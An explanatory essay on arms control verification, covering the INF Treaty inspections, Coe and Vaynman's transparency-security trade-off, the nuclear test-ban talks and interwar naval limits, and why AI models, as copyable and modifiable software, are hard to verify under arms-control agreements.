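# Arms control for AI: why software is hard to verify and which risk-reduction measures serve rivals' own interests

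## What is arms control, and how is an agreement checked?

Arms control is restraint that rival states agree on, or practise reciprocally, over the weapons they build, hold or use. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the practice is much older. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Armed forces are now putting artificial intelligence into weapons and command systems, and some governments and researchers want to limit that as well. States developed their methods for checking compliance on objects that an inspector could count, weigh and measure. AI is mostly software, so it is unclear how many of those methods would work for it.

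The usual definition of arms control dates from 1961, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Under this definition, nobody has to disarm, and the parties can still regard each other as enemies. Gallagher explains in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that Schelling and Halperin worried less about the size of the two nuclear arsenals than about their technical character. A country with a small missile force that the enemy could wipe out has a strong reason to fire early in a crisis, while a country with a larger force that can survive an attack has little reason to. Schelling and Halperin also counted tacit restraint as arms control, where each side holds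 back as long as the other does, without a signed agreement.

### Four kinds of commitment

A definition this wide covers very different promises, and some are much easier to check than others.

Some arms control agreements limit how many weapons each side may have. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, capped both countries' nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Nothing has replaced it, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. To check a limit, each side needs to know roughly how many weapons the other has. A ban on a whole type of weapon requires simpler evidence, because a single confirmed example is a violation.

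A limit on use lets states keep a weapon but forbids them to use it in certain ways. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for instance, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Inspectors have little to examine beforehand, and evidence of a violation usually appears when a state breaks the agreement.

Risk reduction makes accidental or unwanted war less likely without necessarily limiting any weapon. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control includes it, but many people use the term only for restraints on weapons, and that narrower usage is clearer for AI. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 states agreed to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead and to invite observers when more than 17,000 troops took part, but no army shrank as a result. Steps of this type, such as notifications and hotlines, are called confidence-building measures.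 They are usually voluntary, and they make a rival's conduct easier to interpret.

### From declaration to response

Monitoring means gathering information about what another party is doing. Verification, a term people often use interchangeably with monitoring, means judging whether that party is keeping its commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgment at the political level, and two governments can accept the same data but reach opposite conclusions.

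The process usually starts with each party declaring what it has and where. Monitoring follows, and analysts compare what they observed with what the other side declared. Political leaders then judge whether any gap is an error, a misunderstanding or a breach. Their response may be a quiet question, a formal complaint, a matching build-up or withdrawal from the agreement. A United Nations expert panel, quoted by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, described the middle of this sequence as collecting, collating and analysing information to reach a judgment. The process is meant to catch cheating, deter it and reassure parties that are complying.

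In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proof that intrusive inspection would work before it accepted any limits, and the talks deadlocked. According to Gallagher, Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues proposed a lower standard, under which monitoring was adequate if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security. They also thought a suspected violation should lead to more negotiation over what the rules meant and how to fix the problem. Later experience supports this approach to violations. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) found that success in settling compliance disputes often depended on political rather than technical considerations.

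A government can check a rival's compliance in two ways. It can use satellites, seismic sensors, radars and other equipment of its own, which diplomats call national technical means, to monitor the rival from outside its territory and without its permission. It can also use access that the rival grants, such as data exchanges, visits, and instruments on the rival's territory. Access can settle questions that a satellite cannot, but it also reveals things that the inspecting side might exploit.

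### The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty used both routes and every step. In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the negotiations were slow and collapsed at one point. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

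The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban applied whatever type of warhead a missile carried, and that missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. Under the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), both sides also gave up producing and flight-testing the banned missiles. The treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads, so a missile's owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance elements before destroying it. Counting rules were meant to prevent disputes over individual items. If one missile of a type was banned, all missiles of that type were, and a launch canister counted as a full missile unless its owner could prove otherwise.

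The United States then declared 846 missiles at 31 sites and the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, according to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts. The declarations gave each site's coordinates to the second of arc, with photographs of each missile type and the length, diameter and weight of its stages. Both sides updated the figures every six months. Verification also relied heavily on a less conspicuous rule. Until its destruction, a missile had to be at a declared site or in transit between declared sites, and no transit could last more than 25 days. Anyone who spotted an SS-20 elsewhere had therefore found a violation, even without knowing how many SS-20s existed.

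*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) records that the United States had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, mostly without success. The treaty provided for several kinds. In July and August 1988, teams of up to ten people visited the declared sites to check the initial figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans made 114 visits and the Soviets 31. Other teams watched the destruction. Soviet crews blew up SS-20s or burned their stages, and sawed at least 78 centimetres off each launcher's chassis behind the rear axle so that nobody could put it back into service. Further visits confirmed that closed bases had in fact closed. Each side could also demand short-notice inspections of declared or formerly declared sites, twenty a year at first and fewer later.

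Satellites monitored compliance alongside the inspectors. The treaty banned interference with them and, apart from a few normal military practices, banned concealment. Up to six times a year during the first years, either side could name one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty permitted. The host then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, where the other side's satellites could see them.

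Those permitted missiles made the ban harder to check. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile outside the treaty's range limits, at Votkinsk in the Urals, where workers had previously assembled the banned SS-20. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to thirty American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the factory gate around the clock, without entering the plant. They weighed and measured outgoing railcars that were big enough to hold a banned missile, and could scan them with an imaging device to check that the second stage was 3.07 metres long (an SS-25) rather than 2.87 metres (an SS-20). Eight times a year they could pick a missile and have the canister opened. Soviet inspectors had a matching post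 at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement survived some friction, including an episode in March 1990 over one departing railcar that Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point.

The same confusion was possible in the field, where an SS-25 canister on a launcher might have concealed an SS-20. Negotiators chose to measure the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall, which formed different patterns because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains, American inspectors took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the figures. On later visits inspectors measured only the outside of each canister. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile was cleared. If the difference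 was larger, the hosts had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, regardless of the readings. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, these neutron measurements were the only part of the treaty's checking that involved nuclear components. They showed only which type of missile was inside, without exposing the warhead's design.

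By the end of May 1991 the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles, after more than 600 inspections. The inspectors recorded what they had seen in reports signed by both team chiefs, but left it to the two governments to judge compliance.

The right to inspect under the 1987 INF Treaty lapsed on 31 May 2001, after thirteen years, but the ban had no end date (*State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty*, 2001). In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and in 2017 of deploying it. Russia replied that the missile, the 9M729, could not fly beyond 500 kilometres. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged Russia to demonstrate this through the treaty's commission for such questions. The two governments never settled the dispute. The United States gave the required six months' notice and withdrew on 2 August 2019, which ended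 the treaty.

The lapse of inspections may not be to blame. The inspections had covered sites connected with the old missiles, so they could have missed a new missile based elsewhere. The dispute also concerned range, which is hard to determine from the outside because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and flight profile.

The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty were unusually easy to verify. They were metres long, needed special vehicles and came from a few factories. Production was also slow. The Soviet Union had 654 SS-20s after about a decade of deployment, so it could not have cheated by rebuilding the force in a few weeks. Inspectors could also tell permitted items from banned ones. According to a treaty document reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed to distinguish SS-20 launchers from others at the former launcher factory partly by counting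 axles. When two missiles looked alike, inspectors could tell them apart with a tape measure or a neutron detector. These advantages would not have mattered if Gorbachev had been unwilling to let inspectors in, which the Soviet Union agreed to do in principle only in 1986.

### What an AI model is, and where armed forces use it

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for using them. The weights belong to a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input (a sentence, a photograph, a radar return) into an output (an answer, a label, a steering command) through a great many multiplications and additions.

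Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. This processing work is called compute and is counted in arithmetic operations.

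A trained model's weights are stored in a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running the model means loading the file onto chips and giving it new inputs. A single run needs a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and small models can run on a laptop or aboard a drone. The owner can also train the model further, which changes its behaviour but not how the hardware looks. Verification methods that relied on railcars and axles are poorly suited to a file that its holder can copy, alter or hide in minutes.

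In military use, an AI model is one component among many. An autonomous weapon system, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, may combine a model with sensors, ordinary software, a vehicle and an explosive charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists autonomous drones and missiles among current products, along with command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and helps soldiers plan the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy uses AI to sort and analyse information from every branch of the armed forces so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system.

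## Why do rivals so rarely agree to be inspected?

The Soviet Union long resisted inspection before the INF Treaty, and other governments have also refused inspectors, including some that had no banned weapons to hide. This is odd, because an arms race costs both sides a great deal and often leaves neither ahead. Two rivals that each build a hundred missiles could usually have had the same balance for less money by building none. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced.

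Political scientists Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse the access that would expose cheating. A state that intends to comply can let its rival inspect it. With enough access, the rival would notice any violation at once and respond, so neither side would have to trust the other.

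One explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to find the base, who guards it and what else is there.

### The model

Coe and Vaynman model this as a game in which two states, A and B, divide something they both want over many rounds. B might arm, and A tries to find out whether it is. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still invest in arms secretly. If the investment succeeds, both sides see it immediately and B can demand a larger share. If it fails, A may still discover the attempt, and is more likely to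 if B is open to monitoring. But opening up can also improve A's prospects in a conflict.

Without a deal, B arms and refuses inspection, and A either accepts this or responds with war or a build-up of its own. B stays closed because openness would help A in a fight. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, B is not trying to hide the arming itself, which A already assumes. In the model, then, secrecy is not evidence that a state is breaking a promise.

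In a deal, B refrains from arming, and A gives B a better share for as long as it detects no cheating. Sometimes A can watch well enough from outside, with satellites or spies, and B need not open up at all. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal and show that one exists if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. Investing in arms costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is what B could get from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is the weight both states put on the next round relative to this one. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is the most A could offer as a reward, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects it.

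A state that could arm quickly, or gain a lot by arming, therefore needs closer watching. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

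If A cannot see enough from outside, B has to let it in, which makes the deal an open one. An open deal must meet two conditions. First, B must prefer complying to cheating, given the higher chance of getting caught. Second, what A could get by exploiting its new knowledge, plus what B could get by shutting A out and then arming, must not exceed the total value the two have to share. Access therefore has a minimum level, below which B would cheat, and a maximum, above which A would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection arrangement will work.

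If inspections instead revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, even if B could rapidly build a decisive weapon and A could only respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's cheating immediately and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore leaves neither side militarily worse off, and both save money while the deal lasts.

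The trade-off is more severe for some weapons than for others. Inspectors would check a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) by visiting a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that resembles conventional explosives testing. The trade-off is also less severe for a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants, because it has fewer secrets for an inspector to discover by accident than a state whose army runs the factories and also protects the regime.

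### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how the two requirements conflict.

Let R be the value to a state of mutual restraint, T its gain from cheating undetected, K the penalty if its rival catches it, and p the chance of detection. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ (1 − p)T − pK, which rearranges to p ≥ (T − R)/(T + K).

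With R = 4, T = 10 and K = 2, the chance of detection has to be at least 6/12, or 0.5.

Now let D be the security loss from the access needed to reach that chance, and N the value of having no deal. An inspected state suffers this loss whether it complies or cheats, so D does not appear in the first condition. But the state joins only if R − D > N. If N is 0 and D is 1, joining is worth 3 and the deal survives. If D is 6, joining is worth −2 and the state stays out, although it would have preferred mutual restraint to an arms race.

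If the gain from undetected cheating (T) rises to 22, the required chance of detection rises to 0.75, which will usually mean more intrusive access. A heavier penalty (K) lowers the required chance. With T back at 10 and K at 8, one in three is enough. If the alternative is a ruinous arms race worth −3, the state would accept even the access that costs 6.

The illustration assumes that a state loses a fixed amount of security by being inspected, but in Coe and Vaynman's model that loss comes from A's behaviour, because A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors have learned.

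### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations by examining what officials believed about their ability to monitor a rival and about the risks of letting a rival inspect them.

After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The United States had little confidence in what it could see from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

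Inspectors with full access could have settled whether Iraq still had weapons programmes, but that access would have endangered Saddam Hussein. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the programmes and protecting him, and he lived in palaces large enough to hold weapons work. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security, and in captured recordings he and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in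 2003.

The recordings and the pattern of obstructed visits are good evidence that Saddam's fear for his own safety shaped Iraq's conduct. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have kept trying even after he proved that Iraq had disarmed. The model also assumes that A knows how much its access would hurt B. American officials largely did not know this about Iraq, so part of what went wrong may simply have been that they misread Iraqi motives.

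### The great powers between the world wars

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns, since spies and newspapers would report any substantial cheating. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore provided for no inspections.

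A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and armies could expand quickly by calling up men with military training. Britain and France both believed that Allied inspectors had effectively supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, so they knew that inspection could work. France insisted on similar inspections for any wider agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the Admiralty noted was tolerable only while other countries did not know. American officials similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

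This is probably the strongest of the three tests. The same governments, in the same years, accepted limits they could check from a distance and rejected limits that would have required visits, and their internal documents record why. Coe and Vaynman also examined whether states were trying to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little support for that explanation in the records.

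But the British papers show a danger that the two-player model leaves out. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover how little military strength it had to keep that promise. This discovery would have hurt Britain by weakening its ally's confidence, even if no enemy exploited it.

### The superpowers in the Cold War

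American officials described the trade-off almost from the start. A 1951 CIA estimate warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would learn a great deal from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn more from incidental glimpses of Soviet life, because the Soviet Union was so closed.

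Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations to show the effect of better outside monitoring. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either, because inspectors might learn about warhead design. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, a limit on missile launchers that relied on satellites for monitoring. The negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

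The 1964 and 1972 cases differed in more than the quality of satellites. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, the earlier freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and Moscow objected to that too. The two cases are consistent with the theory, but they don't separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of the imbalance in weapons.

The INF talks offer clearer evidence, because the United States dropped its own demand for inspections anywhere at any time after officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American plants. American officials sometimes made inspection proposals that they would have considered unsafe for the United States, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The public record of American offers and Soviet refusals therefore exaggerates how much the two governments differed in their willingness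 to be inspected.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the case studies cannot establish how much of that money better inspection would have saved.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests illustrate the trade-off, but the theory explains part of them poorly. Distant seismic stations could record an underground explosion, but analysts could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often maintained that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its published records of the negotiations.

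TIME's *world test ban chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Washington based its figure on one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 of these tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the United States asked for up to 20.

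In November 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments might reduce the number of annual inspections to between eight and ten. Kuznetsov insisted on two or three. Dean replied that three would in practice mean one, since the United States could never risk using its last inspection with months left in the year. The Soviet side nevertheless came away believing that he had offered two to four. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy accepting that supposed offer.

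Kennedy's reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), corrected the number and tried to address the fear of espionage. He said the United States would accept any reasonable precaution while inspectors travelled, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could examine it freely. He also recognised that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence site, and thought the two sides could agree on how to handle that.

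In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In April, according to unnamed sources in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, British and American envoys suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. By July Khrushchev would no longer permit any. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Underground testing became routine, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University.

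Much of this fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. According to a 1963 American government paper they cite, the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors might pick up information that would help the United States target Soviet forces. And the treaty the parties signed covered only what they could monitor without visits. It is less clear why the Soviets could tolerate three visits but not seven, particularly after Kennedy had offered to control the inspectors' movements.

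Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, interprets both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which found that monitoring capability does not by itself determine what counts as "adequate". Scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network would detect and how often it would raise a false alarm, but they cannot say how much remaining risk a country should tolerate. For example, the number of unidentified tremors was a scientific question, but seismology did not require Dean's ratio of one visit for every five.

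Opponents of a treaty can use the gap to argue against it. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on the geology, the cost of digging and whether the digging would reveal the test. Daley describes how opponents of a comprehensive test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, then treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the technique would be and what a government would risk by trying it.

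Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that, without the trade-off, both governments could have accepted whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction wanted. That argument works for people who would support a treaty if they were sure of catching violations, but not for people who want the weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1961 for resuming tests because the moratorium was delaying weapons development, an objection that no number of inspections would have resolved.

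### Do better sensors help?

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better instruments can either reduce or increase the risk that inspectors see too much, depending on where a state uses them and whether it can show what the instruments collect.

Inspection by satellite is easier to accept, because a country that already photographs its rival's bases creates no new danger by using the pictures to check a treaty. Small satellites have made such pictures cheap and frequent. Nearly 1,000 of the smallest type were in operation by April 2021, most of them owned by companies and universities. Commercial images also let a government accuse a violator in public without exposing its own intelligence methods. But a rival who knows what satellites can detect also knows when and how to hide. In 1979 American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details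 of their reconnaissance satellites and might use them to evade the SALT II agreement.

Vaynman judges instruments that a rival has to let in by what she calls demonstrable control, meaning whether the two sides can limit what an instrument collects and prove to the host that the limit holds. A fixed camera does fairly well, because the parties can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector does less well, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. A drone is worse still, since it can change course and its owner may be unwilling to reveal how its sensors work. Even piloted flights caused suspicion under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from aircraft with agreed equipment. When the United States left that treaty in 2020, one complaint was that Russia had been learning about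 American infrastructure.

Artificial intelligence makes it easier to monitor a rival from outside, because software can search far more images than analysts can, but Vaynman expects it to discourage agreements that require a country to give inspectors access. The host country used to have a fair idea of which facts were sensitive. Now it can't be sure, because a rival's software might combine a harmless-looking reading with thousands of others and extract something useful. The rival could try to reassure the host by explaining the software, but that would reveal a military secret, and the owners of a neural network often cannot explain its conclusions. AI can also help a country cheat by producing false satellite images or working out how to disguise a tank so that image-recognition software classifies it as a delivery truck.

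Vaynman's argument here goes further than her evidence. Of the technologies she examined, only satellites had a history in arms control, and her examples of easily fooled software come from systems that are now at least five years old. Better software would not remove the host's problem, though, because the more a program can infer from scraps of data, the more a cautious government will fear handing them over. Daley describes the result as a loop and applies the idea to the monitoring of AI data centres. A state that fears what a rival could infer releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Sceptics use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the original fear.

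In the numerical illustration above, a better sensor helps if it achieves the same chance of detection while revealing less. The scanner at Votkinsk did this by measuring one stage of a missile without exposing the rest. An instrument that raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 but exposes much more does not help, because weak detection was not what kept the parties from agreeing. Vaynman suggests that rivals build monitoring tools together from the beginning, as American and Soviet scientists sometimes did during the Cold War, so that each side understands the tools' limits. She also thinks monitoring may continue to rely mainly on cameras and human observers, because governments already know how much these methods reveal.

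### What the theory leaves out

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state may miss a violation by its rival but never sees one that did not happen. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying. The test-ban talks were largely about false alarms. The United States detected 60 or more unexplained tremors a year, and it needed on-site visits to confirm which were not nuclear tests as well as to catch any that were.

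The model also leaves out limits on civilian technology. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, military and civilian, and avoided the problem of telling a military lorry from a commercial one. Coe and Vaynman mention this option in a footnote but say the economic sacrifice might be too great. For any technology with valuable civilian uses, a ban that is easy to check may do more harm than the arms race it prevents.

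Coe and Vaynman accept that, in principle, a neutral inspector could solve the problem by examining everything and reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that neither side could infiltrate its staff. Governments have grounds to doubt the second condition because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

The largest assumption is that a deal leaves both sides better off. Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If one country expects a temporary lead to become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring that would make it lose that lead, even if the monitoring revealed no other secrets. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that recognises its advantage.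 In their model, the two sides can always divide the savings because what they are disputing can be split into shares of any size. Outside the model, the weaker country would have to offer concessions worth as much as the lead and then trust the stronger one not to seek more.

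## What makes software harder to check than a missile?

When a Soviet crew blew up an SS-20 in front of American inspectors, that missile was gone, and replacing it would have taken time, a factory and a railcar large enough for the Americans at Votkinsk to notice. Under an agreement on AI weapons, inspectors could not count on destruction being permanent or replacement being slow and visible. Software is harder to check for several separate reasons, and solving one problem often leaves the others in place.

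### Where the older methods fail

The most basic problem is that software is easy to copy. Even a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. At one gigabyte a second, copying it takes about 17 minutes. If a government deletes the file in front of inspectors, they still can't tell whether other copies exist. Under the INF Treaty, keeping a banned missile outside its declared sites was a violation that a satellite might detect, but a satellite could not detect a drive. Developers may not even control all the copies. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the message board 4chan although Meta had tried to limit access.

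Software can also change after inspectors leave. If a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its code, the owner can install the banned version the same day, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. Banning updates would be a poor solution, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to make them, such as fixing a security flaw or countering a new kind of jamming.

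An observer can't tell whether a system is autonomous by looking at it. An autonomous vehicle's cameras and other sensors may be visible, but the algorithm that uses them is not, and a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one of the same type. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the neutron measurements that distinguished SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Trained experts could repeat those measurements and compare them with an agreed standard. No similar test exists for harmful behaviour in an AI system. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet give results that experts in general would accept as conclusive.

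The same model may do civilian and military work. A traffic department and an artillery unit could use the same network, with identical weights, to pick out vehicles in aerial photographs. Allied inspectors faced a milder version of this problem in Germany after the First World War. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that the inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for making arms. Many machines could do both kinds of work, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning unannounced, which Germany had to tolerate because it had lost the war.

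Testing can't fully verify software, because a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose inspectors put a weapon through n independent trials and it never attacks without permission. If its true rate of unauthorised attacks is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, inspectors could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand, which would still allow up to ten unauthorised attacks, on average, in 10,000 missions. This bound holds only if the trials resemble the missions. Thousands of trials can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the inspectors never create.

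States outside an agreement may also obtain the technology soon after the leaders do, because developers release some models' weights for anyone to download. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of GPT-3, a language model, and DALL·E, an image generator, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Both are early models, so these delays are a poor guide to the gap today, but they are short by the standards of arms control. Eight years passed between NATO's offer of talks on intermediate-range missiles and the signing of the INF Treaty. Users can adapt a public model with some further training and skip the costly original run. A limit that binds only the leading states therefore loses much of its effect when other states can download a comparable model.

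### Distinguishability and integration

Many of these obstacles stem from two properties that Vaynman and Volpe use to sort military technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian or permitted use. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how similar its military and civilian development are, whether armed forces deploy it recognisably, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and across military organisations. They judge it by the technology's range of uses and how cheaply people can make and adopt more of it.

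In Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency-security trade-off, a deal needs a minimum level of access and can survive only up to a maximum. Low distinguishability raises the minimum, because a rival needs closer access to rule out cheating when military and civilian versions look alike. High integration lowers the maximum, because access to a technology that is in use everywhere reveals more about other weapons and industries. If a technology has both properties, there may be no level of access that meets both limits.

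Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. Rivals reached agreements, and the technology put few obstacles in their way. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on outside monitoring or on tightly restricted inspections. |
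| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in about half, either with intrusive inspections or with a narrow scope. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. One agreement on the weapons themselves, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

Chemical technology and modern biotechnology fit the table less well than the others because both have few military uses and many civilian ones.

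Soviet long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both, so when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both. By 1971 American intelligence could easily distinguish them. Space rockets had grown larger and still used liquid fuel and well-known launch sites, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. Silos are close to ideal for arms control because they are large, fixed, visible from orbit and useless for anything else.

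Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making SALT I possible in 1972, but Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered independently of the satellites. Both changes happened within a few years, so we can't tell from comparing these two negotiations which mattered more.

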